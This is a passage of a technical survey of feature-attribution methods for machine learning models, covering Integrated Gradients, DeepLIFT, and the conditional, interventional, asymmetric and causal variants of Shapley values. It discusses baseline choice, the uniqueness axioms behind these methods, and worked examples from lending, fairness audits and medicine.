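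Sundararajan and colleagues found that deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation also violate sensitivity (a). Both methods send a signal backwards through the network and block it at some units. LIME isn't guaranteed to satisfy the axiom either, because its altered copies of the input may all fall on the flat part of the function.

### From the gradient to Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids saturation by following the output all the way from the baseline to the input. Let γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′) be the straight line between them, and let g(α) = f(γ(α)) be the output along it. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

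f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα.

As α grows, feature i moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the chain rule gives g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)). Substituting this into the integral gives

f(x) − f(x′) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) dα.

The i-th term of the sum is the Integrated Gradients score of feature i, so efficiency holds by construction. Sensitivity (a) follows. If only one feature differs from its baseline value, every other feature has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and scores 0, so the feature that changed gets the whole difference. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is ½ and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the score is 1. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), each feature gets ½.

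For the theorem, Sundararajan and colleagues required only that f be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove efficiency for functions that are Lipschitz (their rate of change is bounded) and differentiable at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the first condition but can fail the second. For max(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the whole path lies on the line x₁ = x₂, where the partial derivatives do not exist, so the scores are undefined.

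A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, so the scores add up only approximately to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with this difference and adding steps if the two are too far apart. Their highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

### Implementation invariance and DeepLIFT

Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance. DeepLIFT handles saturation differently. For each unit, its Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input, both measured from the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues call this ratio a multiplier and chain the multipliers from layer to layer, much as backpropagation chains derivatives. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, so it is faster than Integrated Gradients.

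The multipliers, however, depend on how the network divides up the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both return 1, and the scores for x₁ and x₂ are:

| Network | DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |

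In the first network, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In the second, the inner sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1, and the contributions of 2 and −1 pass through unchanged. (Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the chain rule does not hold for finite differences. With a single value passing through each layer it does hold, because the intermediate differences cancel. The trouble starts when a unit combines several inputs, as here.)

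They report that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards and keeps the total the same at every layer, also scores the two networks differently. The constant −1 matters here too. According to Sarpong and Commey, a common version of LRP matches gradient times input on ReLU networks without such constants, and gradient times input depends only on the function the network computes.

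Shrikumar and co-authors accept in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) that DeepLIFT is not implementation invariant and that this may count against it in practice, although it gave the best results in their tests. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Two training runs can produce networks that have different parameters but compute the same function, and an applicant should not get different reasons for a refusal depending on which network was used. But an engineer studying how a particular network computes its output may well want scores that reflect its construction.

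### Path methods and the minimum of two features

The derivation of efficiency works for any reasonably smooth path γ from baseline to input. The score of feature i is ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) × γᵢ′(α) dα, and Sundararajan and colleagues call methods that use this formula path methods. They all satisfy efficiency, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, but they can give different scores. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where x₁'s score is the area under the path and x₂'s score is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature ½. A path that raises x₁ from 0 to 1 before changing x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, the same as adding the features one at a time in that order.

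The Shapley value averages the scores from all n! paths that change one feature at a time. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* relates these paths to the straight line by dividing each feature's change into m small steps, treating every step as a separate player, and adding up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. As m grows, paths that take these steps in random order get closer to the straight line, and for a smooth model the totals approach the Integrated Gradients scores.

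Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can still disagree sharply. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because the output equals x₁ all along the straight line (α, 3α). The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because changing either feature alone from its baseline leaves the output at 0, while changing both raises it to 1.

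This contradicts neither uniqueness theorem. Shapley's theorem covers rules that use only the coalition values. Those values are the same at (3, 1) as at (1, 3), but Integrated Gradients now gives 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Integrated Gradients also depends on how f behaves between the baseline and the input, which the coalition values don't include. The theorem for Integrated Gradients covers methods that use a single path, while the Shapley value averages two paths here. Symmetry preservation doesn't favor either method, because it doesn't constrain features with different values, such as 1 and 3.

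Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues object that giving all the credit to one input hides the fact that both matter to a minimum, and they added a second rule, RevealCancel, to DeepLIFT partly for such cases. Integrated Gradients in effect identifies the bottleneck, since a small change in x₂ would make no difference. The Shapley value reflects the fact that the output would be 0 if either feature were missing.

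*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) lists five axioms that both methods satisfy and one more that each satisfies alone. Only the Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that if a model's output never decreases as a feature increases, raising that feature must not lower the feature's score. Integrated Gradients can violate this axiom. In an example where the model outputs the minimum of its inputs, raising x₁ from 1 to 4 increases the output from 1 to 3 but reduces x₁'s Integrated Gradients score from 1 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from ½ to 1½.

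Integrated Gradients instead satisfies proportionality, which means that if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, whereas the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

### Is Integrated Gradients the only method that qualifies?

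Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the uniqueness of Integrated Gradients in two steps, both of which turned out to need further assumptions. They first claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and efficiency, and then that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They added that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all these axioms, but argued against the Shapley value because it requires a lot of computation and uses unrealistic intermediate inputs.

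The first step borrowed a theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a project among its users. In that setting, more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim is false for neural networks, whose outputs can also fall. The exceptions are methods that use paths that double back. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0), the input is (1, 0), and the path makes a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1). For the model x₁x₂, the output is 0 at both ends, but x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores −1. All four axioms hold, yet any average of paths without detours would give x₂ a score of 0, because x₂ would stay at 0 throughout.

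The same detour violates sensitivity (a) for the model x₁(1 − x₂). Only x₁ differs between baseline and input, and the output rises by 1, but x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. Efficiency therefore does not imply sensitivity (a) in general, contrary to what Sundararajan and colleagues had stated. It does for monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the first step by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with efficiency, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. There are still infinitely many of these, including the Shapley value.

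Lerma and Lucas examined the second step and proved that if two features have the same baseline value and the same input value, a monotone path preserves symmetry between them only if it keeps their values equal throughout. When the features' values differ, the axiom does not require this, so the path can be curved. For a zero baseline and positive inputs, for instance, let feature i follow xᵢ × t^xᵢ as t goes from 0 to 1. Features with equal input values stay equal along this path, so the method preserves symmetry. At (1, 3) the path is the curve (t, 3t³), and for the model x₁x₂ it attributes 0.75 to the first feature and 2.25 to the second, while Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to each. Lerma and Lucas offered a similar curve as a counterexample to uniqueness, but they called it artificial and saw no reason to abandon the straight line, which they regard as the simplest path that works.

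*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) closes the gap with affine scale invariance, which says that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change the scores. If every feature differs from its baseline, a change of units can turn the baseline into (0, …, 0) and the input into (1, …, 1). All features then start at 0 and end at 1, so symmetry preservation requires them to stay equal along the path, and converting back to the original units gives a straight line. The bent path above violates affine scale invariance because its exponents depend on the units.

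Their four characterisations rest on different assumptions:

| Methods considered | Assumptions that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods that use one monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Efficiency, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (plus non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks) |
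| All methods with a baseline, for smooth (analytic) models | A fixed rule for products of powers, and continuity under Taylor approximation |

Symmetric monotonicity compares features by their score per unit of change. If the output responds at least as strongly to feature j as to feature i everywhere between baseline and input, j's score per unit must be at least as high as i's. In (x₁ + x₂)³ the output always responds equally to both features, so their scores per unit must match. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement, giving each feature 36 per unit, but the Shapley value gives them 34 and 46. The rule for products of powers divides credit in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, x₁ gets 100/101 of the output, whereas the Shapley value gives it half.

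The first characterisation excludes the Shapley value by assuming that a method uses only one path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend this restriction on the grounds that single-path methods need less computation. The other three characterisations exclude it with an axiom that one could reasonably reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves say that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. They doubt that a single best method exists and treat the axioms as a guide to where Integrated Gradients is preferable.

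*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still cites the original theorem and proposes a curved path that is also meant to preserve symmetry. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) replaces the straight line with a path built from a matrix decomposition of the difference between image and baseline. It proves symmetry separately, because paths that adapt to the data can lose it. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) goes through the 2017 axioms one by one and explains why its method fails one of them.

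### How the baseline changes the scores

All these theorems take the baseline as given, but the choice of baseline affects the result. For example, because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a feature that equals its baseline value scores 0, however heavily the model relies on it. Lundstrom and colleagues note that with the usual all-black baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird cannot get any credit for the classification "blackbird".

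*The many Shapley values for model explanation* suggests using this effect deliberately. If the baseline for a refused loan applicant has the applicant's own age, all the attribution goes to features that the applicant can change. The same choice of baseline could keep age out of the explanation even when the model discriminates by age.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores can be read as dividing up the output itself. They warn that this is not enough, because someone could make tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture of a microscope until the model's output for "elephant" was zero. With that picture as the baseline, the explanation of an elephant picture would include traces of the microscope. The baseline should therefore also contain no signal, which for them means a black image or, in a text model, a vector of zeros in place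 of each word. No real text produces that vector, but they found that it works well, because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

As baselines, black images, blurred images and random noise represent different ideas of what it means for a feature to be missing. Even two baselines with the same output can lead to different scores. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gave scores of 1 and 0 with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is also 0 at (2, 0), but the straight line from there to the input is (2 − α, 3α), with α going from 0 to 1. On the first half of this line, x₂ is smaller and raises the output from 0 to 1½. On the second half, x₁ is smaller and lowers the output to 1. The scores are therefore −½ for x₁ and 1½ for x₂, although the model, the input and the total of the scores are unchanged.

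Another approach is to average over many baselines. Expected Gradients, which *FRInGe* (2026) reviews along with related methods, draws them from a reference distribution, typically the training data. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the scores then sum to f(x) minus the average baseline output. The result depends less on any one baseline, but someone still has to choose the distribution. In the minimum example, an equal mixture of the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0) gives scores of ¼ and ¾, and a different mixture would give different scores. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists further variants that optimise the baseline or change the path.

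In medicine, a natural baseline is the same patient's scan without the disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that if such a baseline differs from the scan only in the diseased areas, Integrated Gradients gives non-zero scores only there. Under certain conditions on the model, a baseline close to this ideal gives similar scores. The scores elsewhere are zero because the method multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the scan and the baseline at each pixel. A hospital's label in the corner of the scan would therefore also score zero, even if the model also relied on it, because the label is the same in both images.

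## Do the axioms give one answer for a real model?

The Shapley value needs a value function, just as Integrated Gradients needs a baseline. Shapley's axioms apply to a game defined by that function, but a trained model does not come with one, so someone has to construct it. Each value function yields its own set of Shapley values, and each set is "unique" by the same theorem. *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, by Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi, lists many variants that researchers have used and concludes that their disagreement makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

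### One function, two sets of scores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ does not depend on x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| v with nothing known | ½ | ½ |
| v with x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
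| v with x₂ known | 1 | ½ |
| v with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | ¼ | ½ |
| Score of x₂ | ¼ | 0 |

The games differ only when x₂ alone is known. Under the conditional rule, the expected output is then 1, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. It is still ½ under the interventional rule, which draws x₁ without regard to x₂.

Both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms. In the conditional game, x₂ is not a dummy, because adding it to the empty coalition raises the value from ½ to 1. It is interchangeable with x₁, so symmetry requires the two to have equal scores. x₂ therefore scores ¼ even though f never uses it, so the dummy axiom does not guarantee a score of zero for every feature the model leaves unused.

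The same thing happened when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease would progress. The fitting procedure set the coefficients of seven of the ten features to zero, but all seven still got non-zero conditional scores. An auditor checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude from such scores that the model uses it.

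Other axioms can also hold for the game and fail for the model. Suppose a model computes 100x₁ + x₂, and the data contain (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 while x₁ = 1 increases the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the conditional score of x₂ from 16.1 to −7.9. The score falls because x₂ = 0 occurs only when x₁ = 1, so x₂ = 0 is a sign of a high output.

Symmetry can fail for the model even when the features are independent and the two value functions agree. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ and each feature is either 1 or 2, with probability p of a 2 for x₁ and q for x₂. At (2, 2), the scores are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ unless p = q, even though swapping the features doesn't change the sum. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output.

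Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional scores violate additivity, but their example changes the set of players. They score y² with y as the only feature and x with x as the only feature, then compare the results with the scores for y² + x with both as features. If both features are players throughout, the scores do add up. The example still matters for random forests because their trees use different features. To get a forest's conditional scores by averaging those of its trees, we have to score every tree on all the forest's features, including those the tree never uses.

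A uniqueness theorem is still possible if the axioms are stated for the model instead of the game. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that only the Shapley value with a single reference input satisfies efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity, plus some technical conditions. Somebody still has to choose that reference. Averaging over many references gives the interventional version, which keeps all of these properties except symmetry.

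### What a copied column does to the other scores

Conditional scores also depend on which columns count as features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues, shows this by adding a redundant feature.

Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1) the output exceeds its average by ¾, and each feature scores ⅜. If we add a column C that always equals B, the conditional scores become 5/12 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. A's score rises, and B and C together get ⅓, less than the ⅜ B had alone.

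The change occurs because A arrives first in half of the orders when there are two features, but in only a third when there are three. A adds ¼ if it arrives first and ½ if B or C is already there. Kumar and colleagues point out that this affects fairness audits. If B is a sensitive characteristic and C is an innocuous one that matches it perfectly, two auditors who disagree about whether to count C will report different numbers for what is effectively the same model.

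If the model does not use C, interventional scores avoid this problem and stay at ⅜, ⅜ and 0. But a retrained model might use C instead of B, and C would get the credit. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the functions x₁ and x₂ give the same output for every input in the data. The interventional scores are ½ and 0 for the first function and 0 and ½ for the second, while the conditional scores are ¼ and ¼ for both.

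### Inputs that never occur

To compute interventional scores, we have to run the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in that example. This does no harm when f = x₁. But the model g = x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₂) also returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so it matches f on all real data. At (1, 0) it returns 11. Its interventional scores at (1, 1) are 3 and −2½, and they are this large only because of its output at (1, 0), an input it will never receive in practice.

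Real data sets have many such combinations. For census data, *Asymmetric Shapley values*, by Christopher Frye and colleagues, gives the example of records that combine "never married" with "husband". Kumar and colleagues describe a data set with an engineered column x₃ = x₁x₂, where drawing x₃ independently almost always breaks the equation. Training gives a model little or no information about such inputs, so its outputs there are largely accidental. A model can also be designed to give particular outputs there. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP uses, so that the explanations look fair.

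The term "interventional" covers two procedures. One draws all missing features together from a real record, and the other draws each feature separately. For the model x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where x₂ always equals x₁, each feature gets ¼ if they are drawn together and ⅜ if they are drawn separately. Drawing them separately produces more impossible inputs, but analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated this version the clearest.

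### The function or the data?

The case for conditional scores is strongest when a model uses a proxy. Suppose a lender's model never uses race but relies on neighbourhood, which is closely associated with it. If race is one of the features being scored, its interventional score is zero, but its conditional score generally isn't. Kumar and colleagues connect this to an earlier argument by Philip Adler and others that a feature's information includes whatever the remaining features reveal about it. Other researchers find it paradoxical that a feature can get credit for an output it doesn't affect.

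Janzing and colleagues defend interventional scores with a causal argument. They distinguish an applicant's actual income from the number entered into the program. Changing that number doesn't change the other entries, even if income and debt are related in the world. The expected output when the known inputs are set to x_S is therefore E[f(x_S, X_R)], which is the interventional value function. This argument requires no causal knowledge about people or loans, because a program's inputs always cause its output. On this view, the interventional function is the correct definition, although Lundberg and Lee used it only to approximate a different one, by assuming that the inputs are independent.

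Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models on simulated data and smartphone motion data. They compared each kind of score with the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, and the interventional scores came much closer. Apart from estimation error, that result was certain in advance, because that product is the interventional Shapley value for a linear model. The experiments show how much the two kinds of score can differ, but not which one a user should want.

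Conditional scores are also harder to compute, because nearly every coalition needs its own conditional average. The obvious method is to average over training examples that share the known values, but with continuous features there may be none. In the extreme case, any single feature identifies the input. Whichever feature is revealed first then gets the whole gap, so all features end up with equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi found that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data made the scores for body mass index and sex identical. Averaging over similar patients helped, but the scores then depended on how similar the patients had to be.

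Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, tested many ways to estimate these averages. Methods that assume a particular family of distributions were generally the most accurate when that assumption was nearly right. When the distribution is unknown, they recommend either a generative model of the features or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. They say the choice between conditional and interventional values is still debated, and cite an argument by Ian Covert and others that only conditional values are consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

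Readers can't tell from the name "SHAP" which version a study used. TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for tree models, originally estimated conditional averages from the number of training examples in each leaf. These estimates were only partly conditional, since a feature that no tree used got zero regardless of its correlations with other features. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases use the interventional version by default. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist because attributions mean little unless the study also states the assumptions behind them.

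### Using causal order

Frye and colleagues accept the conditional value function but question symmetry. They argue that if x₁ causes x₂ and completely determines it, we might want to give x₁ all the credit. Asymmetric Shapley values do this by averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the example f = x₁, if x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ scores ½ and x₂ scores 0. If x₂ causes x₁, the scores are reversed, and all the credit goes to x₂, which f doesn't use.

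Kumar and colleagues write that this also solves the problem of the copied column. If C is an effect of B, C should score zero and leave the other scores unchanged. C does score zero, but the other scores change if all permitted orders have equal weight, as in Frye and colleagues' standard scheme. Three orders put B before C, and A comes first in only one of them. A therefore still gets 5/12 instead of ⅜, and B gets ⅓.

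Frye and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included marital status, education and occupation. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. Sex explained about 3% of the model's accuracy, largely because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

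They reversed the order to answer a different question. They simulated college admissions in which more men than women got in, 62% against 38%, only because women applied more often to the competitive department. In a second data set, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. Putting department before gender measures what gender adds once we know the department. Gender's score was close to zero in the first data set and clearly positive in the second. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two cases, because gender generally gets a non-zero score in both.

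A method that can answer both questions can give a wrong answer to either if the assumed causal order is wrong. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal knowledge would cancel the method's benefits, and Kumar and colleagues consider the dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) prove that asymmetric values can be computed exactly in polynomial time in some settings where computing ordinary SHAP values is #P-hard, which means that a fast exact algorithm for the ordinary values is unlikely to exist.

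Do-Shapley values keep symmetry and change the value function instead. They use v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)], the expected outcome if someone set the features in S to the values s in the world and let the consequences follow. This differs from Janzing and colleagues' intervention, which changes only the program's inputs. It also differs from conditioning, because giving an employee a degree doesn't change their age, although learning that they have one can change our estimate of it.

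Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with four quantities that are each high (1) or low (0). The probabilities of a high value are:

- Age: 0.25
- Education: 0.25 + 0.5 × age
- Seniority: 0.1 + 0.25 × age + 0.5 × education
- Salary: 0.1 + 0.5 × education + 0.3 × seniority

For an employee with high age, education and seniority, the probability of a high salary is 90%, compared with an average of about 39%. The equations give these scores in percentage points:

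| Method | Age | Education | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 31.3 | 19.5 |
| Conditional | 11.5 | 20.7 | 18.5 |
| Do-Shapley | 14.1 | 25.6 | 11.1 |
| Asymmetric, in causal order | 30.0 | 16.3 | 4.5 |

Every row adds up to the same gap of about 51 points, apart from rounding. Age gets zero in the first row because the salary formula does not contain it. Seniority gets a large share in the second row partly because senior employees tend to be educated. In the third row, seniority gets credit only for its own effect on salary, and age gets credit for its effects on education and seniority. In the last row, age gets credit for all its effects before education and seniority get any.

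Earlier work on do-Shapley values needed a separate formula for each coalition. Parafita and colleagues train one causal model of the data and use it to simulate all the interventions. They still need to know which variables cause which, and they say their results are sensitive to mistakes in this causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) infers the graph from data and adjusts the scores by the estimated strength of causal effects, but Frye and colleagues note that methods for discovering causal graphs vary greatly in performance.

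Conditioning can produce misleading scores even with two features. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) consider a diabetes test that some patients take after eating breakfast. Blood glucose is 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise, and 15% of patients have diabetes. At the noise level they assume, a patient with a reading of 129 almost certainly has diabetes after a breakfast with 10 units of carbohydrates, still has a 15% chance of it after 60 units, and is very unlikely to have it after 110. High carbohydrate intake therefore gets a negative score, which wrongly suggests that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

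As a remedy, Martin and Haufe propose setting the other features by intervention while observing the one under study. Setting the glucose level by hand breaks its connection with both carbohydrate intake and diabetes, so carbohydrate intake scores zero. That score is correct if the question is what causes diabetes, but it would misdescribe a good diagnostic model, which has to use carbohydrate intake to interpret the glucose reading.

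### What an average says about a model that is not additive

Kumar and colleagues object to more than the value function. They also argue that Shapley values do not serve the purposes for which people want explanations, and that they are uninformative about non-additive models. This last objection is about averaging a feature's contributions across coalitions. In a linear model with independent features, a feature contributes the same amount to every coalition, so averaging loses no information.

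When features interact, a feature's contribution depends on which other features are present, and averaging hides that dependence. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the models 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ and 4x₁ + 5x₂ both give x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the first model's output by 6 and the second's by 4. A user can't work out this difference from the scores, and a different value function would not help if the features were independent. Kumar and colleagues' complaint is too strong if the user only wants to divide up the output, but it is fair if the user wants to know what changing a feature would do.

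### Other axioms for the importance of a variable

Some statisticians reject the efficiency and dummy axioms for the related task of measuring how important a variable is across a whole data set. Here v(S) is usually how much the variables in S improve prediction. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depends only on the first. The second still got a positive Shapley value. In theory its share is 18%, because it explains 36% of the variance alone and none after the first feature, and the Shapley value averages the two.

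Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that the dummy axiom is too weak, because with this value function it guarantees a score of zero only to a variable unrelated to both the outcome and the other variables. A scientist looking for the genes that matter in a disease could end up with many irrelevant ones. They also cite the objection that efficiency can distort importance when variables are correlated or interact, because it forces the scores to add up to a fixed total.

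They review a replacement set of axioms that Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman proposed in 2024:

- Functional dependence: a variable has zero importance exactly when the best prediction of the outcome does not depend on it.
- Freedom from correlation: importance must not change with the correlation between a variable and the others.
- Linear agreement: in a linear model, importance is the square of the coefficient.

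Reyero Lobo and colleagues doubt that everyone should want the second of these. A house's number of rooms and its floor area carry much of the same information about its price. Someone interested in what each variable adds may want to give both less importance, while someone choosing useful predictors may not. They therefore propose a single "minimal axiom", that a variable has zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome once we know all the other variables.

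The total Sobol index is one measure that satisfies this axiom under standard assumptions about the noise. It is the increase in the best achievable squared error when a variable is unavailable. In the simulated example, the first feature gets 64% of the explained variance and the second gets 0. The scores do not add up to 100% because the second feature can partly replace the first. If the second feature were a perfect copy of the first, both would score zero, since neither adds anything once the other is known. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no variable is an exact function of the others, so someone has to decide which copy to keep and remove the rest first.

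## Can scores that obey the axioms rank features wrongly?

When all features are independent, the interventional and conditional value functions agree, and much of the dispute in the previous section disappears. The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his collaborators argue that SHAP scores can mislead even then. They compare the scores with explanations from formal logic, which identify the features that guarantee a prediction. By this standard, SHAP can give a score of 0 to a feature that determines the output and divide all the credit among features that don't affect it.

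### Explanations that guarantee a prediction

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use a model with three features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is x₂, and if x₁ = 0, the output is x₃. For example, a lender might consider salary (x₂) if an applicant is employed (x₁ = 1) and business profits (x₃) if not.

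At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. To find an abductive explanation, we fix all three features, then try to release them one at a time without letting the output change. We can release x₁ because x₂ and x₃ are both 1, but then we can't release either of those, so {x₂, x₃} is an abductive explanation. Releasing x₃ first gives {x₁, x₂} instead, so every feature is relevant. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0 and the only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}. Here x₃ is irrelevant because the lender doesn't consider an employed applicant's business profits.

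A feature's relevance depends on the input as well as the model. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) check every subset of features for a four-feature decision tree at (0, 0, 0, 0) and find that {x₂, x₃, x₄} is the only abductive explanation, so x₁ is irrelevant at that input. At (0, 0, 0, 1), however, changing x₁ alone changes the output from 1 to 0.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that we can change to get a different prediction. For the lender's model at (1, 1, 1), the contrastive explanations are {x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one, and a feature that appears in no abductive explanation appears in no contrastive one. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

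### A decisive feature that scores zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, analyse a decision tree with three features. Features x₁ and x₂ can be 0 or 1, x₃ can be 0, 1 or 2, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. When x₁ = 1, the output is always 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 7 for one input with x₂ = 1, 4 for one input with x₂ = 0, and 0 for the other four, including both with x₃ = 2.

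The input to explain is (1, 1, 2), and its output is 1. x₁ alone guarantees this output, so x₁ is relevant and the other two features are irrelevant. SHAP uses the average output when only some features are known:

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 17/12 |
| x₂ | 5/3 |
| x₃ | 1/2 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/2 |
| x₁, alone or with others | 1 |

In a third of the orders, x₁ arrives first and lowers the average by 5/12. In a sixth, it arrives after x₂ but before x₃ and lowers the average by 2/3. In the remaining half, it arrives after x₃ and raises the average by 1/2. The score of x₁ is therefore −5/36 − 4/36 + 9/36 = 0. The feature x₂ changes the average only when it arrives first, and its score is 1/12, or about 0.083. The score of x₃ is −1/2.

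The scores sum to 1 − 17/12 = −5/12, so efficiency holds. The other axioms hold too, because these are exact Shapley values. The dummy axiom does not require x₂ and x₃ to score 0, since both change the average output while x₁ is unknown.

This example is weaker than it looks because the tree is a classifier whose classes are named 0, 1, 4 and 7. Averaging these numbers makes little sense if they are only labels. People usually explain the score of one class instead. If we count the predicted class as 1 and every other class as 0, the output is x₁ and the SHAP scores are ½, 0 and 0, which agrees with the features' relevance.

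The lender's model does not have this weakness, because its output is already 0 or 1. At (1, 1, 1), x₁ is relevant but scores 0. At (1, 0, 1), x₃ is irrelevant but scores 1/8, because high business profits make approval more likely as long as we don't know that the applicant is employed.

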